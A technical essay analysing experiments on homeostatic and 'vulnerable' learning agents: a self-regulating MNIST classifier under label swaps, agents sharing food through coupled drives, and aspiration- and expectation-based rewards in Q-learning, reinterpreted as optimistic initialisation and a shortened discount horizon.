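Yoshida's three-arm agent can choose and eat as well when it is nearly starved as when it is in balance. But a starving animal gets weaker, which makes it harder to find food. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, call an agent vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, as the animal's does.

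The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in 2019, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, that machines would adapt better if their own functioning were at risk. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their suggestion that a robot concerned with its survival "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters", so that nobody would have to program a response to every situation. They expected such a machine to discover its basic goals and values for itself, and to merge its senses into a single assessment of its situation, for example by learning which lip movements go with which sounds.

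A designer would still have to decide what can harm the machine, much as the designer of a homeostatic agent chooses its set points. But the prediction about adaptation can be tested, and *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tests it on a program with no body.

### How a digit changes the network

The program is a neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of labelled images. Its learning is supervised, so it adjusts its connections to reduce the error between its own labels and the correct ones. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. In most programs the experimenter sets this rate, but here digits from 5 to 9 raise it and digits from 0 to 4 lower it.

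The network can refuse a digit. For each image, it goes through these steps:

1. It labels the image.
2. From the label, it predicts whether the digit would raise or lower its learning rate.
3. It simulates itself on recent labelled examples, once at its present rate and once at the changed rate.
4. It accepts the digit if the changed rate gives better accuracy. Otherwise it refuses, and the rate stays where it is.

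Suppose the learning rate is 0.010 and the network labels an image as a 7, which would raise the rate to 0.011. In simulation, the network gets 81 of 100 recent examples right at the old rate and 83 at the new one, so it accepts the change. Suppose it then labels the next image as a 2, which would lower the rate back to 0.010. If it again does better at 0.011 in simulation, it refuses the change.

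Man and colleagues describe accurate recognition as "desirable to the agent itself", because the network depends on the label to predict what a digit will do to it. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, it bases its decision on the wrong prediction. Mistaking a 7 for a 9 does no harm here because both raise the rate, and 40 of the 90 possible confusions between digits are harmless for the same reason. The network can reject any digit that would make it learn worse, so it is at risk only when it misclassifies a digit or its simulations are misleading.

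### Swapping the labels

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between data and labels. Man and colleagues produced it by swapping the labels of two classes during training. Swapping 3 and 8, for example, leaves the images unchanged but makes "8" the correct label for a handwritten 3. The network then has to unlearn the old association and learn the new one.

They varied the number of swaps per epoch (one pass through the training data). MNIST's standard training set has 60,000 images, so 10 swaps per epoch means one every 6,000 images, and 500 means one every 120. At the faster rate, the network trains on only about 12 images of each of the ten classes between swaps.

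A single swap reduces a perfect classifier that has stopped learning from 100% to 80% accuracy. If the pairs are chosen at random, its expected accuracy after k swaps is

0.1 + 0.9 × (7/9)^k

This gives 36% accuracy after five swaps and 17% after ten, compared with 10% for random guessing. At 500 swaps per epoch, ten swaps take only 1,200 images, so a network that learns too slowly always uses outdated labels.

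Man and colleagues repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST, which has ten types of clothing instead of digits, and ran 20 replicates of each condition. They compared the homeostatic network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose rate wandered at random. The random condition helps show whether an effect comes from how the homeostatic network adjusts its rate or only from the rate changing.

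### Where the homeostatic network did better

When the labels never changed, the homeostatic network did slightly worse than the one with a constant rate. The two performed almost equally up to about 10 swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps, the homeostatic network did much better, and the constant-rate network had fallen almost to chance.

A running average shows why a higher learning rate can produce this pattern. Suppose a program estimates a quantity by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. After 120 observations, data from before then still make up 89% of the estimate if α is 0.001, but only 0.2% if α is 0.05. When the quantity isn't changing, however, noise in the observations gives the estimate with the higher α about fifty times as much variance. Neural networks are more complicated, but they involve the same trade-off between forgetting quickly and averaging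 out noise.

The size of the advantage at 500 swaps therefore depends a good deal on the control's learning rate. A rate that suits a fixed dataset works poorly when the labels change every 120 images, and accuracy close to chance suggests that the control's rate was much too low. A fair comparison would use the best constant learning rate for each swap rate. The homeostatic network also gained little at 10 swaps per epoch, which is already much more change than occurs in most real data. A spam filter may have to adapt to new kinds of spam, for example, but the labels "spam" and "not spam" seldom swap meanings.

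### Seasons of change

No single learning rate is best when the pace of change varies, so a self-regulating network should be most useful in those conditions. Man and colleagues tested this with "seasons", in which periods of frequent swapping alternated with calmer ones. The homeostatic network again did better than the controls, but its learning rate did not fall in the calm periods, when a lower rate would have made it more accurate.

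If the rate rises once and then stays high, a network that starts with a high constant rate should do about as well over the seasons as one that regulates its rate. This weakens the case that regulation produced the benefit.

The acceptance rule may partly explain this. In a calm period the network is already fairly accurate, and a small cut in the learning rate may make no visible difference on a limited number of recent examples. If both simulations get 97 out of 100 right, the change is not an improvement, so the network keeps its current rate. A rule that chose the lower rate in a tie might have brought the learning rate down.

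The word "homeostatic" applies only loosely here. Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's agent, this network has no set point. It only compares two learning rates at a time, and nothing returns the rate to its earlier value once the disturbance is over. Tahmasbi and Jothimurugesan's *Drift Surf* handles a similar problem without referring to homeostasis. Its algorithm has a stable state, in which it watches closely for changes in the data, and a reactive state, in which it responds quickly while guarding against false alarms. It can then return to the stable state.

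### What the digits add

The homeostatic network's procedure is also a search over learning rates. At each image, it tests a small change on labelled data and keeps it if it helps. One could remove the digits' influence by tossing a coin to decide whether to try a higher or a lower rate. About half of the images in MNIST are of digits from 5 to 9, so the proportions of higher and lower rates tried would be much the same as before.

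Man and colleagues did not run this control. Neither the constant nor the wandering rate can replace it, because neither uses labelled examples to choose a learning rate. If the coin-tossing network did as well as the homeostatic one, the gain would come from the search rather than the vulnerability. If it did better, the digits would have reduced the gain from the search.

The digits can only restrict the search, since the network may have to wait for a suitable digit and may misread it. The network's learning rate depends on the result, but nothing in the procedure makes this dependence improve classification, because the connections still learn from the correct labels in the usual way.

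There was also no comparison with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that gives each connection its own step size based on the size and consistency of its recent corrections. Adam wouldn't necessarily have done better, because it was not designed for concept shift and its steps still scale with a base rate that the experimenter picks. *Cogra* (Miyaguchi and Kajino, 2019) describes a closer rival, which tunes the learning rate automatically so that a forecasting program can keep up with changing data. Polatidis (2025) reviews more than 120 studies of learning from data that change over time, so there were many other candidates.

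The experiment supports the more modest claim that a network can still learn well when its inputs alter its learning rate. The 2022 abstract presented the results as showing the advantage of "skin in the game" for "fluid intelligence". The NeurIPS abstract of *Need is All You Need* omits this claim and says that vulnerability "can confer some benefits", which is closer to the evidence.

### Why Man and colleagues don't call it reinforcement learning

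A reinforcement learning agent uses its reward to correct its value estimates, but the reward normally doesn't change the learning rule. In *Need is All You Need*, the consequence of a classification directly affects the classifier. Man and colleagues distinguish their method from reinforcement learning on this basis. The network also has no table of values and doesn't add up future rewards.

The distinction between this classifier and an agent that learns from reward is not sharp. Accepting or refusing a digit is a choice between two actions, and one could call the improvement in simulated accuracy its reward. The network would then be an agent with a discount factor of zero, which considers only the immediate result. Still, the experiment tested a way of regulating the learning rate, which limits what we can conclude from it about homeostatic reward.

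A reinforcement learning agent could use such a mechanism. The corridor agent would benefit from a learning rate that rose when the food vanished and fell again later. The error-driven learning rate that Dubey and colleagues gave their conventional agent works similarly. It needs no simulation, and it falls by itself once the predictions are accurate again.

### Agents that share a drive

Yoshida and Man made agents that learn from homeostatic reward vulnerable again, and asked when one agent would feed another. Their simplest world has a possessor, which controls the food, and a partner, which can do nothing. Each has either high or low energy. An agent with high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and stays there until it gets food. At each step the possessor either eats or passes the food to its partner. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

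The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose its own energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food gives the possessor a 10% chance of running low, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Eating avoids that risk. An agent that minimises only its own drive should therefore always eat, even if it can see that its partner is starving. The end of the run does not penalise it, because its own drive is low at the time.

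Homeostatic coupling changes the calculation by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

Leaving the partner hungry now carries a penalty of 1.47 per step, so passing the food is the better choice. Yoshida and Man compared coupled and uncoupled possessors, with and without a view of the partner's energy. The view, which they call "cognitive empathy", is an extra input in the program, and the coupling, which they call "affective empathy", is an extra term in the drive. Only coupled possessors learned to keep both agents alive. They passed food often and indiscriminately when they couldn't see the partner's energy. With the view, they were more likely to pass it when the partner needed it.

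The result held in a corridor of five cells, where the possessor had to carry food from one end to the other, and in an open field where both agents could move. This is not very surprising, because the coupling adds the partner's welfare to the reward. The harder problem is how an agent could know its partner's internal state. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same fixed network, which turns an energy level into an outward "expression" of five numbers. The possessor learned to decode its own energy level from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression.

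In the corridor, coupled agents with a trained decoder kept themselves and their partners alive for 2,147 steps on average, or for 2,625 to 2,812 if they also received information about the partner as input. Uncoupled agents lasted about 350 steps. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats would last 333, so the uncoupled agents had probably learned almost nothing about feeding it. Oddly, coupled agents with an untrained, random decoder still lasted between 1,125 and 1,628 steps. Yoshida and Man suggest that this is related to energy being continuous in the corridor, but they leave the question open.

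Only the open field has the loop in their definition of vulnerability. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, so it can't fetch the food it needs to recover. Accidents can also immobilise an agent. While both agents can move, each has a 0.0005 probability per step of dropping straight to −0.7, so an accident happens about every 1,000 steps. The injured agent then loses 0.001 units of energy per step and has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the run ends. In one recorded run, a coupled agent fetched food for its immobile partner and got it moving again.

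Recovering from an accident is useful, but it is not adaptation to a non-stationary environment, because the rules of the world never changed. Accidents happened throughout training, with the same probability and remedy. The agents also had recurrent networks, which could help them keep track of what had happened.

A better test would change the link between energy and expression that the decoder relies on. If the link changed for both agents, the old decoder would misread the partner, much as a classifier gives wrong answers after its labels are swapped. The possessor could correct the decoder without outside help by comparing its own expression with its own energy. If the link changed only for the partner, this comparison would not reveal the error, because the decoder would still be accurate for the possessor.

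## A reward built from expectations and comparisons

An agent doesn't need a simulated body to have a subjective reward that differs from the objective one. Dubey and colleagues gave their agents no energy level and no set points. The agents use ordinary Q-learning, but in place of the objective reward r they learn from a well-being reward f:

f = w₁ r + w₂ [ r − Q(s, a) ] + w₃ ( r − ρ )

The expectation term, multiplied by w₂, is the objective reward minus the agent's current table entry for the action it just took. The comparison term, multiplied by w₃, is the objective reward minus the aspiration level ρ, which the designer sets. Each weight lies between 0 and 1. Dubey and colleagues call f the agent's happiness, but they score each agent only by the objective reward it collects.

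Suppose all three weights are 1, the aspiration level is 0.9, and the agent takes an action whose entry is 0.5. If it finds food, the three parts are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the reward is 1.6. If it finds nothing, they are 0, −0.5 and −0.9, and the reward is −1.4. As the agent gets used to finding food there, the entry rises and the reward for the same food falls.

The expectation term resembles the reward prediction error but leaves out the value of the next state, so it compares the reward from a single step with an estimate of all future rewards. If that estimate is 5 for staying at the food, a step that brings the usual reward of 1 has an expectation term of −4. Dubey and colleagues chose this version to represent short-sighted expectations and note that it ends up negative in many environments.

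### The corridor before and after the food moves

In the four-cell corridor, the agent starts in cell 1 with a table of zeros, and the food is in cell 4. An agent that learns only from the comparison term, with an aspiration level of 0.95, gets −0.95 for every step that ends in an empty cell. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for the action it took drops to −0.095. Untried actions still have entries of 0 and now look better, so the agent soon reaches cell 4. The reward there is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is enough to keep it at the food.

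If an agent receives only the objective reward or only the expectation term, its table stays at zero until the agent finds the food by chance. Starting from cell 1, this takes 18 steps on average if a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is but still counts as a step.

At step 50 the food moves to cell 1. The agent that learns from the objective reward doesn't find it before the run ends. The comparison agent now gets −0.95 for each step at the old food location, and an agent with both the expectation and comparison terms gets even less, about −2. In the run that Dubey and colleagues show, the agent with both terms found the new food before the comparison agent did.

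They give two reasons for the difference. First, neither of the faster agents valued the food site very highly. With γ = 0.99, the value of staying there converges to 100 for the objective-only agent, 5 for the comparison agent and 1.04 for the agent with both terms. Second, the faster agents received a strongly negative reward as soon as the food was gone.

The corridor is simple enough to check how much each part contributes. Suppose an agent has never tried moving left from cell 4, so that this entry is still 0. With weights of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unrewarded steps before "left" looks better than "stay" is:

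| Agent | After 40 steps at the food | After a very long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Objective only | Never | Never |
| Comparison only | 3 | 52 |
| Expectation and comparison | 7 | 7 |

The objective-only agent's entry for staying shrinks by 0.1% per step but never reaches zero, so an untried move never looks better. The comparison term removes this obstacle. Adding the expectation term helps only after a long stay. After 40 steps, about as many as the corridor run allowed, the comparison agent's entry for staying has risen only to 0.20, and the comparison agent leaves sooner than the agent with both terms. Which of the two found the food first in a single run may therefore have been luck.

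### Scores in the larger worlds

The main experiments use a 7-by-7 gridworld divided by walls with gaps. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and one action in ten doesn't have its intended effect. It starts near the bottom left, about 12 steps from food near the top right. Two cells contain poison, with an objective reward of −1, and two are sinkholes that are very hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues report similar results without the poison and sinkholes.

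They ran three versions. In the simplest, the agent lives for 2,500 steps and can stay at the food once it gets there. In another, reaching the food sends the agent to a random cell, so it has to learn the way from everywhere, and it lives for 12,500 steps. In the non-stationary version, the agent can stay at the food, but every 1,250 steps the food moves to a different corner, and a life lasts 5,000 steps. The table gives the mean objective reward over 100 worlds for the best agent of each kind, with the standard deviation in brackets:

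| Agent | Fixed food | Fixed food, agent sent away | Moving food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 1,322 (645) | 383 (185) | 840 (578) |
| Expectation only | 1,447 (589) | 385 (215) | 1,483 (767) |
| Comparison only | 2,097 (219) | 772 (180) | 2,669 (540) |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 (243) | 757 (179) | 2,846 (588) |

The comparison term makes a large difference in all three. Because one action in ten doesn't go as intended, even an agent that knows where the food is spends only 90 to 95% of its steps there. It would score roughly 2,250 to 2,350 points over 2,500 steps, so the comparison agent's 2,097 is not far from the best possible score. The objective-only agent scored less, and its score varied three times as much from world to world, as expected if it has to find the food by chance.

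The expectation term did little on its own when the food stayed in one place. Its lead of 125 points over the objective-only agent is only about 1.4 standard errors. Dubey and colleagues also tested agents with both terms. Adding the objective term to the expectation term only multiplies r by a larger constant, which doesn't change what the agent does at a given learning rate. These agents should therefore have done at least as well as the expectation-only ones, but the best of them scored 1,322, so a gap of 125 points can apparently arise by chance.

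When the food moved, the expectation-only agent scored 643 points more than the objective-only agent. The objective-only agent scored 840 points, fewer than it could have collected in the first 1,250 steps, and its reward rate shows that it did not find the food again after a move. The best agent scored 2,846 points, far below the roughly 4,500 that an agent told immediately of each move could collect.

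The agents in the first column explored at random on 1% of their steps and had a learning rate of 0.9. In the non-stationary world, the best comparison agent used an aspiration level of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. The best agent with both terms had w₂ = 0.1, w₃ = 0.6, the same aspiration level, and a learning rate that grew with the prediction error. We can use the best settings for each world to work out what the extra terms did to Q-learning.

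### A fixed aspiration is a high starting value

For an agent with only the comparison term, the error in the Q-learning update is

w₃ r − w₃ρ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Now define a second table, Q⁺, by adding the same number to every entry:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w₃ρ / (1 − γ)

This is the kind of substitution that linked homeostatic reward to a plain penalty in the second section. Written in terms of Q⁺, the error becomes

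w₃ r + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)

The aspiration level no longer appears in the error, which is now w₃ times the error of an agent that learns from the objective reward alone. As in the homeostatic case, the two agents make the same choices and differ only in their starting tables. A comparison agent that starts from zeros behaves exactly like an objective-only agent whose entries start at w₃ρ/(1 − γ), which is optimistic initialisation.

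With w₃ = 1 and ρ = 0.95, the constant is 0.95/0.01 = 95. The objective-only agent's reported value for staying at the food is 100. Subtracting 95 gives 5, which matches the value reported for the comparison agent.

The comparison term lowers the final value of every action by 95. A fully trained objective-only agent values "stay" in cell 4 at 100 and "left" at 99, while a fully trained comparison agent values them at 5 and 4, so both have to overcome a difference of 1. The low value of 5 therefore can't be why the comparison agent is quick to leave. Starting untried actions at 0 helps it, because 0 on its scale corresponds to 95 on the objective-only agent's scale.

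At a fixed learning rate, the weight w₃ only rescales the table, so an agent that learns from r and starts at ρ/(1 − γ) behaves the same way as the comparison agent. The comparison agent that scored 2,097 had ρ = 0.9, so it was equivalent to an objective-only agent with a starting value of 90. Living at the food forever in that world is worth about 90 to 95, so the agent initially valued every untried action about as highly as being at the food. In the version that sends the agent away from the food, the best aspiration level was 0.05, which corresponds to a starting value of 5. That agent collected 772 points in 12,500 steps, or 0.062 per step, and a lifetime at that rate is worth about 6.2. In both worlds, then, the search settled on a starting value close to what a good agent could earn.

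The equivalence also explains why an agent with half the optimism scored almost as well. This agent had the objective and comparison terms, both weighted 0.4, and the same aspiration level of 0.9, and it scored 2,095. Its reward is 0.8r − 0.36, so relative to the food its aspiration level is only 0.45 and its starting value 45. Until an agent receives its first non-zero reward, it makes the same choices from any positive starting value, because all its entries shrink in proportion. The exact starting value therefore matters little in a world where the agent has to find the food only once.

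### Published proofs and the conditions they need

Before these experiments, Wiewiora (2011) had already proved a more general result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Potential-based shaping assigns a potential Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Wiewiora showed that an agent with this extra reward makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). The result covers ε-greedy agents. If Φ has the same value c in every state, the extra reward is −(1 − γ)c at every step, and choosing c = w₃ρ/(1 − γ) gives the comparison term.

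The proof compares two agents that have had the same experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict" because of this requirement. For agents with a value table, however, the requirement does not have to be enforced. Both agents begin with the same ranking of actions, so they choose each action with the same probability and have the same chance of each result. If both get the same result, their rankings still agree afterwards. Chance may give the two agents different experiences in any one lifetime, but their average scores over many lifetimes must be equal.

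The task must also have no end states, which is a more serious condition. If episodes can end, a fixed aspiration is subtracted only until they do, so it penalizes the agent for every step it stays in the task. Suppose that food 12 steps away and poison one step away both ended the episode. With ρ = 0.9 and w₃ = 1, walking to the food would give a discounted total of about −9.3, and stepping on the poison −1.9. The comparison agent would learn to take the poison, whereas a fully trained objective-only agent would not, whatever its starting value.

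*Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) addresses this problem. It shifts the values so that a table of zeros is optimistic, which amounts to subtracting 1 − γ from the reward at each step, and adjusts the final reward to compensate when an episode ends early. With γ = 0.99, the subtraction is the same as an aspiration level of 0.01.

None of the worlds in the table has end states. After reaching the food, the agent either can stay there or is sent to another cell, and Dubey and colleagues ran each life as a single episode. The equivalence therefore applies to their comparison agents.

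Even so, they write that comparison "cannot be reduced" to optimistic initialisation, citing an assessment in their supplement. That can't be true in general for a fixed aspiration level in these worlds, because an objective-only agent with a starting value of 90 and the same learning and exploration rates must match the comparison agent on average. A test could still find a difference if it used another starting value, such as 1, which corresponds to a different agent with an aspiration level of 0.01. The statement does hold for an aspiration level that changes during the agent's life, because a starting value is set only once.

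*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) presented the same idea a month later and extended it to neural networks. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the far corner and nothing elsewhere, subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning much faster at finding the goal. It also beat ε-greedy exploration and a method that rewards the agent for visiting places it has rarely been. Both papers make the same change to the reward, but Sun and colleagues describe the result as exploration driven by curiosity, while Dubey and colleagues describe it as the effect of high aspirations.

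With a neural network, it is easier to subtract a number from the reward than to make the network start with a particular high value for every state and action. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses reward shifting for this purpose, in agents that learn to adjust the settings of another algorithm.

Subtracting a number from the reward can also help for a reason that has little to do with exploration. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan and colleagues subtract a running estimate of the average reward. In one of their examples with γ = 0.99, centering changes the values of three states from 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the learner no longer has to estimate a large shared number before it can tell the states apart. The researchers found that Q-learning then earned considerably more reward,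 especially with γ close to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports an average improvement of about 11% from centering on a set of simulated control tasks. The estimated average works much like an aspiration level that the agent learns for itself, which the agents of Dubey and colleagues could not do.

### Why the optimism survived the first move

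If the comparison term is only a starting value, it seems strange that it helped in the non-stationary world, where the food first moved after 1,250 steps. In *Continual Optimistic Initialization for Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Dey, Ault and Sharon (2024) point out that optimistic initialisation is of limited use in changing environments, because exploration stops once the values have converged.

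In these experiments the values had not converged. If the best comparison agent, which had a learning rate of 0.1, spent all 1,250 steps at the food, its entry for staying there would move only 71% of the way from its starting value to its final one. Entries for cells it seldom visited would change much less, and an agent that finds the food quickly leaves much of the grid unvisited. When the food disappeared, the entries around the old site soon fell below those of the unexplored corners, where the food might now be. The objective-only agent also had unexplored corners, but it valued them at zero, and its outdated entries for the old site stayed above zero.

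This advantage should fade if the food stays in each place for longer. Once the comparison agent has tried every action often enough, its table is the objective-only agent's table multiplied by w₃ and lowered by a constant, and both agents react in the same way when the food moves. All the moves in the published experiment came within 5,000 steps of birth, so a version with, say, 100,000 steps between moves would test this.

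Dey and colleagues restore the optimism by adding a bonus to every entry each time the values along the agent's preferred routes converge. Their method beat other exploration strategies on four of six benchmark tasks and matched the best of them on the other two. Raising the aspiration level ρ during the agent's lifetime would have the same effect, since it would increase the constant difference between the two tables.

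### The expectation term shortens the agent's horizon

The expectation term subtracts w₂Q(s, a), which differs from entry to entry, so it can't be replaced by a starting value. It can be absorbed into other settings of the learner. For an agent with all three terms, the Q-learning update is

Q ← Q + α [ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) r − w₃ρ + γ max Q′ − (1 + w₂) Q ]

where Q is the entry for the action just taken and max Q′ is the highest entry in the next state. Taking the factor (1 + w₂) outside the brackets gives

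Q ← Q + α(1 + w₂) [ r̃ + γ/(1 + w₂) × max Q′ − Q ]

with r̃ = [ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) r − w₃ρ ] / (1 + w₂). This is ordinary Q-learning with a rescaled and shifted reward, a learning rate of α(1 + w₂) and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂).

For the corridor agent with expectation and comparison terms, w₂ and w₃ are 1 and ρ is 0.95. At the food, r̃ = (2 − 0.95)/2 = 0.525, and the effective discount factor is 0.99/2 = 0.495. Staying there forever is therefore worth 0.525/(1 − 0.495) = 1.04, which matches the reported value.

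An agent with a low discount factor gives most weight to near-term rewards, so it has a smaller estimate to unlearn when the food disappears. Even w₂ = 0.1, the smallest non-zero weight in the search, lowers the effective discount factor to 0.9, so the next reward makes up a tenth of the value of staying instead of a hundredth. Each unrewarded step at the old site then lowers the estimated value of staying about eleven times as fast.

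Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) had derived a closely related result in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that estimate the value of a fixed policy, and showed that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to penalising the square of each estimate, apart from rescaling the reward and the learning rate. Dividing the discount factor by 1 + w₂ corresponds to a penalty of (w₂/2)Q², whose slope, w₂Q, is the amount the expectation term subtracts. In their small gridworlds, a lower discount factor improved the estimates most when the agent had little data. An agent whose food has just moved is in a similar position, because most of its data are out of date. But the benefit was smaller when some states got far more visits than others, as happens when an agent sits at its food.

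### Learning rates above 1

The expectation-only agent that did best with moving food had w₂ = 0.9 and α = 0.9. Its effective discount factor was 0.52. Its effective learning rate was 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, so each update moved the entry past its target by 71% of the original error. None of the objective-only agents could overshoot like this, because the highest fixed learning rate in the search was 0.9.

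In the corridor example, the whole gain comes from the learning rate. Suppose the agents are fully trained and make no random moves, and the food moves from cell 4 to cell 1. The expectation-only agent with these settings reaches the new food on its 11th step. An objective-only agent with α = 0.9 reaches it on its 26th, and lowering that agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.52 makes no difference.

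If staying at the food is worth V, then moving left and coming back is worth γV. One unrewarded step lowers the entry for staying to [1 − α(1 − γ)]V. If the learning rate α is at most 1, this can't be less than γV, so one unrewarded step is never enough to make the agent leave. With a learning rate of 1.71 and a discount factor γ of 0.52, the entry for staying drops to 0.18V, well below the 0.52V for moving left.

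Overshooting also pushes some entries below zero. In the same example, the entry for going right from cell 3 falls from 0.99 to −0.24 the first time the agent returns and finds no food. In a larger world, a negative entry makes the many untried actions, still at their starting value of 0, look better. An expectation-only agent can therefore get some of the exploration that a comparison agent gets from its aspiration level, but only after it has found food and then lost it. This would explain why the expectation term helped in the non-stationary world and did almost nothing when the food stayed in place.

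Such a high learning rate would be risky with noisier rewards, because the agent would also overcorrect after every chance variation. In the gridworld, each cell has a fixed reward, and only the agent's movements are uncertain.

### What the search was allowed to change

Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the three weights, but kept the discount factor at 0.99 and the starting values at zero. They list the fixed discount factor as one of the limitations of their work and suggest further study of how it interacts with expectations and comparisons.

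Algebraically, varying ρ amounts to varying the starting value, and varying w₂ amounts to varying the discount factor and extending the range of learning rates. The search could therefore adjust all of these for the agents with well-being rewards, while the objective-only agent kept one starting value and one discount factor. Because the score is the total objective reward over a life, the discount factor is not part of the task, and a designer is as free to tune it as the learning rate. Starting values deserve the same attention, since *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in a 25-by-25 gridworld these values determined whether an agent could use a shaped reward at all.

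Two objective-only baselines are missing. The first has a starting value of 90 and should match the comparison agent's 2,669 points in the non-stationary world. The second corresponds to the best agent with both terms, which had w₂ = 0.1, w₃ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.9. This baseline has a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting value of 7.7, on a scale where living at the food forever is worth 10. It should reach about 2,846 points if its error-driven learning rate is rescaled to match. Dubey and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could run both baselines.

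When the food moves, an agent with a fixed aspiration collects more than three times as much food as the objective-only agent. These baselines would not change that result, but they would show that the gain comes from optimism about untried actions, which an agent can have without comparing anything with an aspiration level.

The evidence that expectations add something to comparisons is weaker. The agent with both terms beat the comparison-only agent by 177 points, or about 2.2 standard errors if one treats the two sets of runs as independent. But the search tried far more agents with both terms, so it was more likely to find one that scored well by chance. At a fixed learning rate, there are only 20 distinct comparison-only agents, one for each aspiration level, but up to 2,000 combinations of w₂, w₃ and ρ. The two winning agents also used different learning-rate rules. There is good reason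 to expect some benefit from expectations, because the algebra shows that a shorter horizon speeds up unlearning, but measuring that benefit would require a fresh set of worlds.

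## When high aspirations help and when they hurt

If a fixed aspiration level works like a high starting value, an agent should explore for too long when its level is too high and settle too early when it is too low, so performance should peak somewhere in between. Dubey and colleagues found such a peak for the comparison agent, at an aspiration level of 0.05, in the 7-by-7 world that sends the agent away from the food. They then tested the agents in a larger world, and later in bandit tasks where the aspiration level could change during the agent's life.

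### A larger world with rarer food

The larger world is a 13-by-13 grid, in which the shortest route from the start to the food takes about 24 steps, twice as many as before. It also sends the agent away from the food, and a life again lasts 12,500 steps. Agents without the comparison term did very badly. The best agent with only that term collected 103 points (standard deviation 40). Adding the expectation term raised this to 130 (43), and an agent with all three terms collected 134 (48).

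The expectation term added 27 points, about 4.6 standard errors, which is better evidence that expectations help than the result with moving food. The comparison-only agent did best with an aspiration level of 0.001, the lowest value tested, so a lower one might have done better.

To find out what was going wrong, Dubey and colleagues removed the poison and the sinkholes and always sent the agent back to its starting position. The comparison agent now scored 132 (16) and the agent with both terms scored 145 (11). In one life, the comparison agent visited some empty cells near the food more often than the food. From the cell directly to the left of the food, its final policy took three steps to reach the food instead of one. The researchers suggest the agent had developed a form of aversion to the food.

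### How an agent can learn to avoid food

They illustrate the idea in the four-cell corridor, with a rule that returns the agent to cell 1 whenever it reaches the food in cell 4. They deliberately set the aspiration level to 0.6, although the best level here is 0.2. With a weight of 1, a step into an empty cell then earns −0.6 and a step into the food earns 0.4. Aversion develops as follows:

1. The agent finds the food, and its table soon favours going right in every cell.
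2. Each visit to the food puts it back in cell 1, two unrewarded steps from the cell next to the food. A complete trip earns 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.8, so the entries in cell 1 keep falling.
3. The estimated value of stepping into the food is 0.4 plus 0.99 times the highest entry in cell 1. Once that entry drops below −0.404, the total is negative.
4. The entry for going right in cell 3 falls as well, and the entries in the cells before it follow. Actions that the agent has seldom tried have fallen less, so they now look better than going to the food.

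In the published run, the agent preferred to go right in every cell at step 20. By step 60, it preferred to go left in cell 1 and stay in cell 2. By step 100, it again preferred to go right in every cell.

This recovery makes sense if the aspiration level acts as a starting value. A level of 0.6 corresponds to an objective-only agent whose entries start at 0.6/0.01 = 60. The best possible policy collects one reward every three steps, which is worth about 33. All the entries therefore start at nearly twice that value, and the agent has to keep trying every action until that action's entry has come down. A level of 0.2 corresponds to a starting value of 20, which the entries for going right can rise above, so the agent can settle on going right.

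So an aspiration level is too high when it exceeds the highest average reward per step the agent could earn, which is one third in this corridor. Dubey and colleagues describe the averse agent as too pessimistic, but one could equally call it too optimistic about everything it hasn't tried enough.

The agent with both terms did not develop the aversion. Its expectation term subtracts the current entry, so a negative entry raises the reward. If the entry is −2 and the weight w₂ is 0.5, the term adds 1 on an unrewarded step, which stops the entry from falling much further.

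### Noise may explain the detours

Aversion of this kind cannot explain what happened in the 13-by-13 world. An agent that knew the way could collect a reward about every 24 steps, or 0.04 per step, forty times the aspiration level of 0.001. Even endless steps without food would be worth only −0.001/0.01 = −0.1. The return to the start can therefore cancel at most about a tenth of the 0.999 the agent gets for the food, so stepping into the food always has a clearly positive value.

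The detours may come from noise instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, two unnecessary steps lower the value of reaching the food by only 2%. One action in ten goes wrong, and the comparison agent in the full version of this world had a learning rate of 0.5, so a single accident moved a value estimate halfway to a new target. Under those conditions, estimates can easily be off by 2%, which is enough to rank a detour above the direct route.

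The best agent with both terms had w₂ = 0.6, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.99/1.6 = 0.62, by the algebra for the expectation term. Two extra steps then lower the food's value by 62%, so the agent can tell a detour from a direct route much more reliably. An objective-only agent with a discount factor of 0.62 and slightly optimistic starting values would test this explanation.

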